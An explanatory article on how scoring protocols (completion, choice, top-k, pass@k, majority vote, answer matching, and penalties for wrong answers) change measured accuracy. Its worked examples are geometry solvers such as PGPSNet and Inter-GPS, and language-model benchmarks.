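# Scoring generative solvers: completion, choice, top-k and pass@k accuracy

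## What a solver produces and where a score is taken

A generative solver is a computer system that answers a problem by writing out a solution, such as a chain of reasoning, a formula or a piece of code. Some solvers are specialised, such as neural networks trained only to solve school geometry problems, while others are general language models that handle geometry among other tasks. Researchers compare solvers on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers, and usually report accuracy, the share of problems a solver gets right.

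A solver can write many solutions to the same problem, and some may be right while others are wrong. Accuracy therefore depends on the protocol, the full set of scoring rules, which covers how many attempts the solver has, whether it sees answer options, how it settles on one solution and how failures count. Completion accuracy is the share of problems where the solver commits to a correct answer without using any options. Choice accuracy is the share where the solver ends on the correct one of several given options. Top-k accuracy and pass@k give credit when any of k solutions is right.

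The scoring protocol can considerably change the gap between two models. *Blind Spots* (2026) compared the large model GLM-5.2 with the small model Tmax-9B on tasks that an AI agent carries out in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 led by 17.7 percentage points when each model had one attempt per task, and by 8.0 points when one success in 32 attempts was enough.

### One problem from start to finish

One multiple-choice problem is to find the hypotenuse of a right triangle with legs 6 and 8. The options are 7, 10, 12 and 14. The correct answer is 10, because 6² + 8² = 100.

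The solver begins by generating candidates. A candidate is one solution to the problem, whether or not the solver ever submits it. Here each candidate is a program, a solution written as executable steps. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *GeoQA*, devised a small language for such programs and used it to annotate 4,998 problems from Chinese middle-school exams. The language has 18 operations, among them ordinary addition and two forms of the Pythagorean theorem, one for finding the hypotenuse and one for finding a leg. Suppose a solver writes four programs in this language and ranks them from most to least likely:

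| Rank | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PythagoreanAdd(6) | error: a number is missing |
| 2 | PythagoreanMinus(8, 6) | 5.29 |
| 3 | PythagoreanAdd(6, 8) | 10 |
| 4 | Add(6, 8) | 14 |

The results come from the executor, the software that runs a program and returns its value or an error. PythagoreanMinus(8, 6) runs without error, but it treats 8 as the hypotenuse and returns √(64 − 36), about 5.29. An executor can detect a malformed program but not a well-formed one that solves a different problem.

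Next, a selector picks one of the four. A selector is any rule that chooses without seeing the reference answer, which is the known correct answer supplied with the problem. "Take the first program that runs" is one example. Finally, the scoring script compares the selected value with the reference answer, which here is 10.

General language models go through the same stages, but less visibly. When a candidate is a page of prose ending in a number, the script only extracts the number because there is nothing to execute. When the candidate is computer code, the executor typically runs it against unit tests, which are small checks that feed the code an input and inspect the output.

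### Where the candidates come from

A neural solver writes a solution one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or, in a formula language, an operation or a number. At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Decoding turns these probabilities into text, and the decoding method determines what kind of score is possible.

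Greedy search takes the most probable token at every step. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can miss a likely solution that begins with an unlikely token. Suppose one opening token has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while another has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy search picks the first token and ends with a solution of probability 0.30, although the second token would have led to one of probability 0.36.

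Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial solutions at each step. With a beam width of ten, it extends each of the ten most probable partial solutions by one token, keeps the ten most probable results and repeats until the solutions are complete. With a width of two, it would have found the 0.36 solution above. It does not guarantee finding the most probable solution, since that solution can be dropped early. It returns a list ranked by probability, which can be used to compute top-k accuracy. This is the share of problems where a correct solution is among the k highest-ranked candidates.

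The ranking reflects the probability the network assigns to each piece of text, not the probability that the solution is correct. In the triangle example, the highest-ranked program does not run. The candidates also tend to resemble one another. *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) observed that most of them usually descend from a single strong partial solution and differ only slightly, so ten beams are much less useful than ten separate attempts.

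Random sampling works differently. At each step the solver draws the next token at random according to the probabilities, so that running it again can produce a different solution. A setting called temperature controls how far the draws spread: a low temperature concentrates them on the likeliest tokens, and a high one gives unlikely tokens more of a chance. (Top-k sampling, which limits each draw to the k likeliest tokens, is one more decoding method and has nothing to do with top-k accuracy.)

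Samples have no meaningful order, so they cannot be scored by rank. Each is an independent draw from the same distribution, so every problem has a success probability p, the chance that a single draw is correct. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026) writes this as p = Pr[Correct(R) = 1], where R is one response that the model generates under fixed decoding settings. The natural estimate of p is the fraction of correct samples. The paper uses five samples per problem, so its estimates can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The value of p depends on the model, the settings and the language of the question, as well as on the problem.

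To compare the two methods, suppose the four triangle programs have probabilities 0.30, 0.22, 0.20 and 0.08. Many rarer programs share the remaining 0.20, and some of these, with a combined probability of 0.05, also arrive at 10, for instance by listing the legs in the other order. A random draw then gives the right answer with probability p = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. Beam search on the same network puts the right answer in third place, and neither result can be deduced from the other.

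The success probability p varies widely between problems in one benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives three example problems on which OpenAI's early coding model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Pass@1 is the average success rate of one attempt across all problems. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct, averaged over problems. Unlike pass@1, it rewards variety among attempts. For one of the paper's models, the best sampling temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

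A scorer does not always control these settings. The Chinese company Moonshot documents a model in its Kimi family that has a fixed temperature and returns only one answer per request, so 32 attempts require 32 requests. A temperature of zero also does not guarantee identical answers. *GYROval* (2026) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large model at temperature zero produced 80 different texts.

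### Picking one candidate

A correct candidate among many is of limited use to someone who needs one answer. The common ways to select one are majority vote, which takes the most frequent final answer, and choosing the candidate with the highest score. The score may be the network's own probability or the output of a separate model trained to judge solutions. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, report that choosing the highest-scoring candidate gives close to perfect accuracy when the scores are perfect, but that accuracy drops drastically when they are not.

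A verifier, by contrast, checks whether a candidate is correct, as a test suite does for code or a proof checker does for mathematics. Chen, Tworek and colleagues compared the two using a version of Codex with extra training, which solved 37.7% of their programming problems with a single sample. With 100 samples per problem, it solved 44.5% when the selector took the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, and 77.5% when the unit tests themselves identified a working sample.

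The same gap remains in recent work on factual questions. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) drew 32 samples per question from a Qwen model on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. Majority vote chose a correct answer on 77.1% of questions and a learned selector on 77.8%, while at least one sample was correct on 87.9%. That last figure is the upper limit for any selector, since a selector can only choose among the samples.

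### The same four programs under different rules

The table below applies several protocols to the triangle. The solver and its ranked list stay the same throughout.

| Rule | Answer that counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 | none (the program does not run) | wrong |
| Completion: first program that runs | 5.29 | wrong |
| Choice: option closest to that value | 7 | wrong |
| Choice: random option if that value is missing | any of the four | right one time in four |
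| Choice: skip programs whose value is missing | 10 | right |
| Top-3 | any of the first three results | right |

Geometry researchers have used all of these. In *A Multi-Modal Neural Geometric Solver with Textual Clauses Parsed from Diagram*, Zhang, Yin and Liu (2023) defined completion as taking the first executable program, and choice as picking the correct option, or a random one if the solver's answer is not among the options. Their definition doesn't specify whether the solver tries the other programs in its list before guessing. The closest-option rule comes from *Inter-GPS* (2021), whose solver searches through geometry theorems, picks the option closest to the value it finds, and picks at random only if it finds no value. The executor used by Chen, Tang and colleagues treats a program as failed if its value matches no option, and moves on to the next. If every program fails, it reports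 "no result" instead of guessing.

Skipping helps the triangle solver because 5.29 is not among the options, so that answer can be ruled out. It would not have ruled out the fourth program's answer, 14, which is an option because a student gets it by adding the legs. If that program had ranked above the correct one, the skipping rule would have returned 14 and the verdict would have been wrong. Top-3 would still have been right if the program giving 5.29 had dropped to fourth, with 14 in second place and the correct program in third.

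### Which protocols are stricter

Some orderings always hold if every protocol scores the same candidates. Top-1 accuracy never exceeds top-3, and top-3 never exceeds top-10, because adding candidates cannot remove a correct one. Top-1 also never exceeds completion, because if the highest-ranked program is correct, it runs and completion selects it. Completion never exceeds choice under any of the three fallback rules above, provided that the correct answer is among the options and the script matches values the same way for both. The fallback applies only when the committed value is missing from the options, and in that case completion has already failed.

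A similar chain holds for independent samples. Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is at most pass@1, which is at most pass@k. With the triangle's p of 0.25 and three attempts, the values are about 0.02, 0.25 and 0.58.

Completion and top-3 are certain to form such a chain only if the script removes programs that crash before taking the first three. Zhang and colleagues describe top-3 as the less strict of the two, but without that step, a solver whose first three programs crash and whose fourth is correct succeeds on completion and fails on top-3.

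How choice accuracy compares with top-k accuracy depends on the fallback rule. Under the skipping rule, choice accuracy cannot exceed top-k accuracy over the full list of candidates, because the answer always comes from a candidate. It can be higher or lower than top-3 accuracy when the list is longer than three. Under the random and closest-option rules, choice accuracy can exceed even full-list top-k accuracy, because these rules can mark a problem as solved when no candidate was correct. For example, a program that returns 9.6 for the triangle gets full credit under the closest-option rule.

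The random rule can raise a score substantially when a solver often returns no result. With a beam width of one, the best solver in *GeoQA* scored 46.3% and returned no result on 41.2% of problems, so guessing among four options on those problems would have added about ten points. At a beam width of 100, only 2.86% of problems had no result, and guessing would have added less than one point.

These guarantees hold only if the candidates stay the same. A language model may write different solutions when it sees the four options in its prompt, for example by working backwards from each option. Its choice accuracy will probably still be higher than its completion accuracy, but this has to be measured.

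## One geometry solver scored three ways

Zhang and colleagues defined completion, choice and top-3 scores for their neural solver, PGPSNet, and published them alongside the scores of three other solvers. The solvers rank differently depending on the score used, and on one test set the choice scores are higher than random guessing can explain.

PGPSNet takes the diagram as an image, the question as text, and short statements about the diagram, such as which points lie on a line and which lengths are marked. Human annotators wrote these statements for the experiments, so the scores don't reflect errors software would make in reading the diagram. PGPSNet outputs a program in a language of 34 operators, most of which stand for a theorem or formula. Gougu, the Chinese name for the Pythagorean theorem, takes two legs and a hypotenuse, with a placeholder for the unknown side. For the triangle with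 legs 6 and 8, Gougu(6, 8, V) sets the hypotenuse as the unknown V, and the executor solves the equation.

The researchers trained and tested on PGPS9K, their own collection of 9,022 textbook problems, including 2,891 from Geometry3K, the benchmark released with Inter-GPS. They used two test sets and trained separately for each. The test set labelled Geometry3K has 589 problems from that benchmark's original test set. The one labelled PGPS9K has 1,000 problems covering all 30 problem types in the collection.

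For each problem, PGPSNet produces ten candidate programs by beam search, and all three scores come from that list. As before, completion uses the first program that runs, choice falls back on a random option, and top-3 counts a problem as solved if any of the first three programs is correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Scoring the programs themselves instead of their answers generally gave lower figures.

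| Solver | Completion: Geometry3K | Completion: PGPS9K | Choice: Geometry3K | Choice: PGPS9K | Top-3: Geometry3K | Top-3: PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGPSNet | 65.0 | 62.7 | 77.9 | 70.4 | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| Geoformer | 36.8 | 35.6 | 59.3 | 47.3 | 62.5 | 62.3 |
| NGS | 35.3 | 34.1 | 58.8 | 46.1 | 62.0 | 60.9 |
| Inter-GPS, annotated diagrams and text | 69.0 | – | 75.9 | – | – | – |
| Inter-GPS, annotated diagrams | 64.2 | 59.8 | 71.7 | 68.0 | – | – |
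| Inter-GPS, own parsers | 44.6 | – | 56.9 | – | – | – |

NGS is the neural solver published with GeoQA, and Geoformer is a 2022 solver from some of the same researchers. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt both for these tests. Inter-GPS has no top-3 score because its search returns one value or none.

PGPSNet's percentages on the 589 Geometry3K problems correspond to 383 solved on completion, 459 on choice and 475 on top-3. So on at least 92 problems, one of the first three programs was correct but the first program that ran was wrong.

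The size of an improvement also depends on which score is used. Zhang and colleagues pre-trained part of PGPSNet by hiding 30% of the words and symbols in problem descriptions and training the network to restore them. On Geometry3K this added 26.6 points to completion, 16.2 to choice and 15.9 to top-3. Without pre-training, the network had a correct program among its first three on 64.8% of problems, but its first working program was correct on 38.4%. Pre-training helped the network find more solutions and helped it even more to rank them correctly, and better ranking raises completion more than the other two scores.

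### A ranking that changes with the rule

On Geometry3K, Inter-GPS with annotated diagrams and text scores 4.0 points higher than PGPSNet on completion and 2.0 points lower on choice. These margins, about 24 and 12 problems, are small for a test of this size. Two equally good solvers that made their mistakes independently could easily differ by four or five points by chance. Comparing the two solvers' results problem by problem would give a more sensitive test.

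PGPSNet's lead on choice also depends on the details of the run. The Inter-GPS paper reported 78.3 with full annotations, using all 601 problems in the original test set and the closest-option rule. That figure would put Inter-GPS slightly ahead on choice as well.

Inter-GPS with annotated diagrams but ordinary text is a closer match for PGPSNet, which also used annotated diagrams. On completion, PGPSNet scores 65.0 and Inter-GPS 64.2, a difference of about five problems. On choice, PGPSNet leads by 6.2 points. PGPSNet therefore looks about equal to Inter-GPS or clearly better, depending on which score is reported.

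### How much of the gain is guessing

The most that random guessing can add to a completion score is easy to calculate. Suppose a solver guesses on every problem that it fails on completion. With four options it will be right on a quarter of them on average, so its expected choice score is

completion + (100 − completion) / 4.

This is a ceiling because some failures never lead to a guess. If a solver's wrong answer matches one of the wrong options, the solver picks that option.

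For PGPSNet on Geometry3K, the ceiling is 65.0 + 35.0/4 = 73.75, and the published choice score is 77.9. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap. PGPSNet failed 206 problems on completion, and guessing on all of them would get about 52 right, with a standard deviation of about 6. Under choice scoring it got 76 of them right, almost four standard deviations more.

Dividing the gain by the number of failures makes solvers of different strength easier to compare. The recovery rate is the share of completion failures that become successes on choice, or (choice − completion) / (100 − completion). Guessing alone can raise it to at most 25% on average.

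| Solver | Recovery rate, Geometry3K | Recovery rate, PGPS9K |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-GPS, own parsers | 22% | – |
| Inter-GPS, annotated diagrams | 21% | 20% |
| Inter-GPS, annotated diagrams and text | 22% | – |
| NGS | 36% | 18% |
| Geoformer | 36% | 18% |
| PGPSNet | 37% | 21% |

Inter-GPS stays a little below 25% everywhere, as expected from a solver that usually fails by finding no value at all and then guesses. On Geometry3K, the three neural solvers recover far more than guessing would, and at nearly the same rate, although PGPSNet is much stronger than the other two.

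The extra recoveries most likely come from the rest of the candidate list. *Plane Geometry Problem Solving with Multi-modal Reasoning* (Cho, Qin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the usual multiple-choice rule for solvers that output values, which is to skip values that match no option and count the first one that does. GeoQA's executor applies this rule. It gives a neural solver with ten candidates several chances to recover from a bad first program, while Inter-GPS outputs only one value. NGS could recover many problems this way, since a correct program is among its first three on 62.0% of problems but is the first to run on only 35.3%.

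Zhang and colleagues' definition mentions only a random pick, so this is an inference from the numbers. If it is right, it also explains the reversal between PGPSNet and Inter-GPS. With guessing alone, PGPSNet's expected choice score would be at most 73.75, below the 75.9 that Inter-GPS scores with full annotations.

### The same solver on two test sets

NGS scores almost the same on the two test sets in completion (35.3 and 34.1) and top-3 (62.0 and 60.9), but its choice score drops from 58.8 to 46.1. Geoformer's choice score also drops by about 12 points, and PGPSNet's drops by 7.5. The recovery rates of all three fall from about 36% to about 20%, while that of Inter-GPS barely changes.

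Zhang and colleagues do not explain this. The candidate lists are about as good on both test sets, so the cause has to lie in the step that turns a list into an option. There are two plausible explanations:

- The scoring differed. The scorer may have gone down the candidate list on Geometry3K but guessed as soon as the first answer failed to match an option on PGPS9K.
- The options differed. If the wrong options in PGPS9K more often equal the results of typical mistakes, a scorer that goes down the list will more often stop at a wrong one. This would hardly affect Inter-GPS, which rarely commits to a wrong value.

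A difference in scoring fits the figures better. About a third of PGPS9K comes from Geometry3K, so the 1,000-problem test set should contain a similar share. If NGS recovered 36% of its failures on that third, it must have recovered only about 10% on the rest to reach an overall rate of 18%, which is much worse than guessing. A scorer that goes down the list would have to stop at a wrong option on at least 60% of the remaining failures. The scoring code or the individual results would settle the question. Until then, it is unsafe to compare the neural solvers' choice scores across the two test sets, even though one paper reports both under one definition.

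### Completion and choice scores since 2025

Researchers still publish completion and choice together on these two benchmarks, and some treat the gap between them as a result in itself. In *AutoGPS*, Ping, Luo and colleagues (2025) built a solver in which a language model translates the diagram and text into formal statements, and a symbolic engine then derives the answer by explicit rules. On Geometry3K, its best version scored 75.4 on completion and 81.6 on choice, a gap of 6.2 points. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model that can read images, had a gap of 25.7 points. Ping and colleagues attribute the small gap to the rigour of symbolic reasoning, and the large one to neural models' difficulty answering without options to narrow the possibilities.

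Much of this difference arises because a solver that fails on more problems can gain more by guessing. One that fails on a quarter of the problems can gain only about 6 points, while one that fails on 58% can gain 14.5. The next table compares published choice scores with the guessing ceiling. It includes results from *Verifiable Geometry Problem Solving* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), whose solver, SD-GPS, also combines a language model with a symbolic engine. When the engine gets stuck, the model proposes an intermediate step, and the engine uses it only after verifying it.

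| Solver | Test set | Completion | Guessing ceiling | Published choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Geometry3K | 41.9 | 56.4 | 67.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | PGPS9K | 43.5 | 57.6 | 56.1 |
| AutoGPS | Geometry3K | 75.4 | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| AutoGPS | PGPS9K | 75.3 | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Geometry3K | 82.9 | 87.2 | 87.2 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | PGPS9K | 73.0 | 79.8 | 79.8 |
| SD-GPS | Geometry3K | 86.4 | 89.8 | 90.4 |
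| SD-GPS | PGPS9K | 79.8 | 84.9 | 84.5 |

All twelve choice scores for AutoGPS with three different language models, Kimi-K2.5 and two other general models that Li and colleagues tested equal the ceiling to the first decimal place. Real guesses would move the scores by roughly a point either way, and some wrong answers would match wrong options and lower the scores. The researchers therefore probably calculated these choice scores from the completion scores. If so, the choice column adds no information about these solvers, and the 87.2 for Kimi-K2.5 does not show how well the model does when it can see the options.

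On Geometry3K, Qwen2.5-VL-32B gained 11 points more than guessing could explain, so the options helped it in some other way. On PGPS9K it scored slightly below the guessing ceiling, and its recovery rate of 22% was no higher than AutoGPS's 25%. The contrast that Ping and colleagues draw between the two kinds of solver therefore holds on Geometry3K but not on PGPS9K.

The 2023 reversal happened again with LANS, a 2024 neural solver from the group that built PGPSNet. On Geometry3K, LANS scores lower than AutoGPS on completion (71.3 to 75.4) but higher on choice (82.3 to 81.6). Its recovery rate there is 38%, almost the same as PGPSNet's, which is further evidence that the group scores neural solvers by a more generous rule than a plain guess.

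The highest recent scores come from *BiNSGPS* (2026), which also combines a language model with a symbolic engine. It reports a completion score of 90.5 on Geometry3K, against 77.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and a choice score as high as 95.2. GPT-5.2 matched PGPSNet's 2023 choice score without being given any options. *BiNSGPS* also reports that general models cannot pass 80% on completion, although Li and colleagues measured 82.9 for Kimi-K2.5. Such disagreements are common in this literature. For example, one of these papers gives GPT-4o a completion score of 34.8 on Geometry3K, and another gives 46.3.

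SD-GPS has since surpassed PGPSNet's 2023 completion scores by 21 points on Geometry3K and 17 on PGPS9K. It works from the raw diagram, while PGPSNet used human annotations. Its choice score on Geometry3K is 90.4, close to the human experts' 90.9.

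## Scoring a single committed answer

For completion accuracy, the solver commits to one answer and the scorer checks it against the reference. Anyone computing it must decide which of the solver's outputs counts, how close that output must be to the reference, how to treat failures and how many times to run the test. Papers often mention these decisions only in passing, although each can change the score.

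### Which output counts

The simplest choice is the output of greedy search, but a scorer can also draw one random sample. Abdullaeva, Vasiliuk and colleagues (2026) sampled at a temperature of 0.6 in *NoReGeo*, a benchmark of 2,500 very easy geometry questions. They fixed the random seed, the number from which the software derives its random draws. This makes a run easier to repeat, but another seed could give a different score.

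Solvers that write programs usually produce several and keep the first that runs. *GeoCoder* (Sharma, Dalmia and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to solve geometry problems from images and text by writing Python code. The model writes four programs by beam search and answers with the first that executes. PGPSNet does the same with ten. A longer list gives a solver more chances to find a program that runs, so the list length is part of the evaluation protocol.

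Picking the candidate with the highest model score requires choosing between total probability and average probability per token. Total probability shrinks as a solution gets longer. A three-token program with a probability of 0.7 per token has a total probability of 0.34, while a ten-token program with 0.85 per token has 0.20. The short program therefore ranks higher by total probability, and the long one by the average.

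These rules can give different answers. On the triangle with legs 6 and 8, the first program that runs gives 5.29, while a majority vote over many random samples would probably give 10. Both answers count as completion, because neither rule uses the options or the reference answer.

### Comparing the answer with the reference

Exact match requires the answer and the reference to be identical. It works for labels such as "acute", and Abdullaeva and colleagues used it for their multiple-choice tasks. For numbers, it rejects correct answers written in a different format. If the reference is 10, both "10.0" and "10 cm" fail.

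Numerical tolerance accepts any value close enough to the reference. Sharma and colleagues accept errors of up to 3% to allow for rounding during the calculation. However, some wrong methods also give answers within the margin. For example, a right triangle with legs 1 and 10 has a hypotenuse of √101, about 10.05. A solver that ignores the short leg and answers 10 is only 0.5% off and gets full credit.

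*NoReGeo* instead allows an error of 0.5 regardless of the size of the answer, and applies this margin to each coordinate of a point. The midpoint of the segment from (2, 1) to (3, 0) is (2.5, 0.5). A model that repeats the endpoint (2, 1) is off by exactly 0.5 in both coordinates, so its answer counts as correct. For an area of 400, this margin is much stricter than 3%, which would allow an error of 12. For a coordinate of 0, a 3% margin allows no error.

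Symbolic equivalence uses computer algebra software to check whether two expressions are mathematically equal, so that √28 matches 2√7. The result can depend on what the software assumes about the variables. A right triangle with two legs of length x has a hypotenuse of x√2, which a solver may write as √(2x²). These expressions are equal when x is positive but not when it is negative, so the software can reject the correct answer unless the scorer declares x to be positive.

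A language model can also judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, lists this method for HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 hard questions with open answers. A judge handles differences in units and wording well, but it can accept a wrong answer that looks plausible. If the reference is 12√3, about 20.78, a judge that estimates instead of calculating may accept 20.9. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) warn in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such judges may occasionally score a confident wrong answer as correct.

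A scorer can limit these errors by running a strict check first and sending only the rejected answers to a judge. They can then review a sample of the judge's decisions by hand.

### How failures count

A solver may give no answer because its programs all crash, its output breaks off at a length limit, or the scoring script finds no answer in the text. Completion accuracy counts all of these cases as wrong and divides by the total number of problems. If a solver gets 600 of 1,000 problems right and 300 wrong, and gives no answer on the other 100, its accuracy is 60%. Leaving out those 100 would inflate it to 67%.

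The scoring setup can cause failures too. In *Fuse, Reason and Verify*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) describe PGPSNet-v2, whose executor has a time limit for difficult equations. A correct program can therefore fail because one step takes too long, and a faster computer might produce a higher score. The scorer should rerun any problems affected by a server outage, since the outage is not the solver's fault.

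Abdullaeva and colleagues tried to prevent formatting failures with software that steers the model away from any token that would break the required format. This also keeps the model from reasoning before it answers, which suited a benchmark of geometric intuition but would put a solver at a disadvantage on harder problems.

### One run or the average of several

If a solver samples at random, its score changes from run to run. Avg@N is the mean accuracy over N complete runs, and it estimates pass@1. More runs make the estimate more precise but do not raise the expected score.

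If problem i has success probability pᵢ, the variance of a single run's score on n problems is the sum of all pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), divided by n². Averaging N runs divides the variance by N. The variance is largest when every pᵢ is 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 0.5/√(nN). The table applies this formula to the four benchmarks that Artificial Analysis lists as scored by pass@1.

| Benchmark | Problems | Runs | Largest standard deviation, one run | Largest standard deviation, mean of all runs |
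|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 66 | 3 | 6.2 points | 3.6 points |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 70 | 3 | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| CritPt v2, hard subset | 40 | 5 | 7.9 points | 3.5 points |
| HLE-Diamond | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |

A six-point gap between two solvers on a single run of Terminal-Bench 4.0 could easily be chance. Repeated runs do not remove the uncertainty from having only 66 tasks, since a different set of 66 would give a different average.

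### Selecting an answer without the reference

A scorer can pass the k samples to a selector, such as majority vote (also called self-consistency), instead of averaging them. Researchers call the resulting score maj@k or cons@k (short for consensus).

In the triangle example, a random sample gives the correct answer, 10, with probability 0.25. Suppose it gives 5.29 with probability 0.22 and every other value less often. Among 64 samples, 10 gets 16 votes on average and 5.29 gets 14, and 10 wins about 64% of the time. With 1,000 samples, it wins about 92% of the time. If 5.29 had a probability of 0.35 instead, a 64-sample vote would be right only about 15% of the time, less often than a single sample. Voting therefore helps when the correct answer is the most common one, even if most samples are wrong, and hurts when a particular wrong answer is more common.

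The same 64 samples can produce very different scores. In the original example, avg@64 is about 25%, maj@64 is about 64%, and pass@64 is almost 100%.

The script must leave crashed samples out of the vote. About 30% of the triangle samples crash, so "no result" would win if it counted as an answer. The script must also treat 10 and 10.0 as the same answer, or the correct votes will split, and it needs a way to break ties.

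Best-of-N selection works for proofs and long texts, where voting fails because no two outputs are likely to match. The solver writes N candidates and a judge, which may be the same model, picks one. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this with N = 2 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They told four leading models always to give their best guess, and had each model choose the better of its own two answers. This raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, for example from 71% to 73% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but required a second answer and a judging step for every question.

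### Whether a 64-sample vote is one answer

A vote over 64 samples fits the definition of completion accuracy, and a user could take the same vote on an unsolved problem. Pass@64 is different because someone has to identify the correct sample afterwards.

A 64-sample vote takes about 64 times as much computation as one attempt, although the samples can run at the same time. If one solver scores 70% with a vote and another scores 68% with a single attempt, the second might well score higher if both voted. For this reason, people have criticized charts that put cons@64 scores next to single-attempt scores.

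However, the number of samples does not cleanly separate single-answer scores from multi-answer ones. PGPSNet's completion score is already based on ten candidates. A language model that reasons at length may also use more computation on one answer than another model uses on 64 short ones.

It makes most sense to treat a vote as one answer from a system made up of the solver and its selector. The score should then come with the number of samples and, where possible, the computation used. With the 64 samples already generated, a scorer can also report avg@64, which shows how accurate a single attempt is on average.

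### How much selection adds in PGPSNet-v2

Zhang and colleagues scored PGPSNet-v2 with and without its selection step, which makes it possible to measure selection separately from generation. They call this step a verifier, but it is a selector, because it rules out programs that break geometric rules and cannot tell whether an answer is correct.

The verifier starts with the most probable of the ten candidate programs and checks every step against a store of theorems, at three levels:

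- **Form:** The step must supply the right number of quantities. The geometric mean theorem relates three lengths, so a step with only two fails.
- **Calculability:** The executor must be able to compute a value. A step that asks for x fails if nothing in the program determines x.
- **Semantic:** The quantities must satisfy the theorem's conditions. For the Pythagorean theorem, each leg must be shorter than the hypotenuse, and the legs together must be longer than it.

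The first program to pass every check supplies the answer. The table shows completion accuracy on the 1,000 PGPS9K test problems for three network sizes.

| Checks | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7 | 63.9 | 67.1 |
| Form | 60.8 | 64.6 | 67.5 |
| Form and calculability | 62.4 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Form, calculability and semantic | 63.4 | 66.9 | 69.4 |

For the small network, the verifier raised completion by 3.7 points but top-3 accuracy by only 1.1, from 80.1 to 81.2. Like any selector, the verifier can only change which candidate the solver submits. At least 204 problems had a correct program among the first three but a wrong committed answer without the verifier, and at least 178 did with it. Top-3 accuracy probably rose because removing faulty programs moved some correct ones into the first three.

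The verifier would not have caught the mistake in the triangle example, because the lengths 5.29, 6 and 8 satisfy all the conditions listed above.

The first two checks overlap with the rule of taking the first program that runs, since a program with a missing quantity or an impossible calculation will often crash. Yet they account for 2.7 of the 3.7 points the small network gained. The 2023 definition of completion already skipped programs that crash, but the 2024 paper mentions only choosing the best solution sequence, so the scores without checks may come from the top-ranked program, whether or not it ran. If so, a scorer who already skips crashed programs should expect a gain closer to the one point that the semantic check added.

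A larger network helped more than the verifier. The large network scored 67.1 without any checks, while the small one scored 63.4 with all three checks. With the verifier, the large network reached 69.4 on completion and 82.9 on top-3, so a better selector could gain up to 13.5 points.

### Why guessing beats "I don't know"

Completion accuracy gives zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so guessing never lowers a solver's expected score. Kalai and colleagues (2025) prove that under right-or-wrong grading, abstaining is never the best response, whatever probabilities the solver assigns to the possible answers. In their example, a model that guesses birthdays at random is right about once in 365 tries, so over 1,000 such questions it would score about three points more than a model that always answers "I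 don't know". Nine of ten widely used benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that guessing on multiple-choice questions raises the expected score even when the solver knows nothing, while guessing on open questions helps only if the solver has some idea of the answer.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web article on the 2025 paper, gives SimpleQA results for two of the company's models. The older o4-mini was right on 24% of questions, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting 0.05 points for each error would reverse the ranking.

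The same problem affects geometry solvers. When a symbolic engine finds no value, it has in effect abstained, and completion accuracy counts this as wrong.

### Penalties for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how the scoring works. The question would include a confidence threshold t, and the scorer would give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A guess with probability p of being right then earns on average

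p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 means 3 points and 0.9 means 9 points. Some school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

Their 2026 paper tested how such scoring changes the measured benefit of a simple safeguard. Each of the four models answered a SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Under ordinary accuracy, the safeguard lowered scores by 3 to 13 points. With a penalty of one point per error, it raised them by 7 to 23 points, even though the prompt did not mention the penalty. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, however, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

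One objection is that penalties stated in a prompt often have no effect on how models answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 models on 1,273 medical questions under five penalty conditions, and no model ever abstained. Penalties had more effect on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, where GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21% with a penalty of 100 points.

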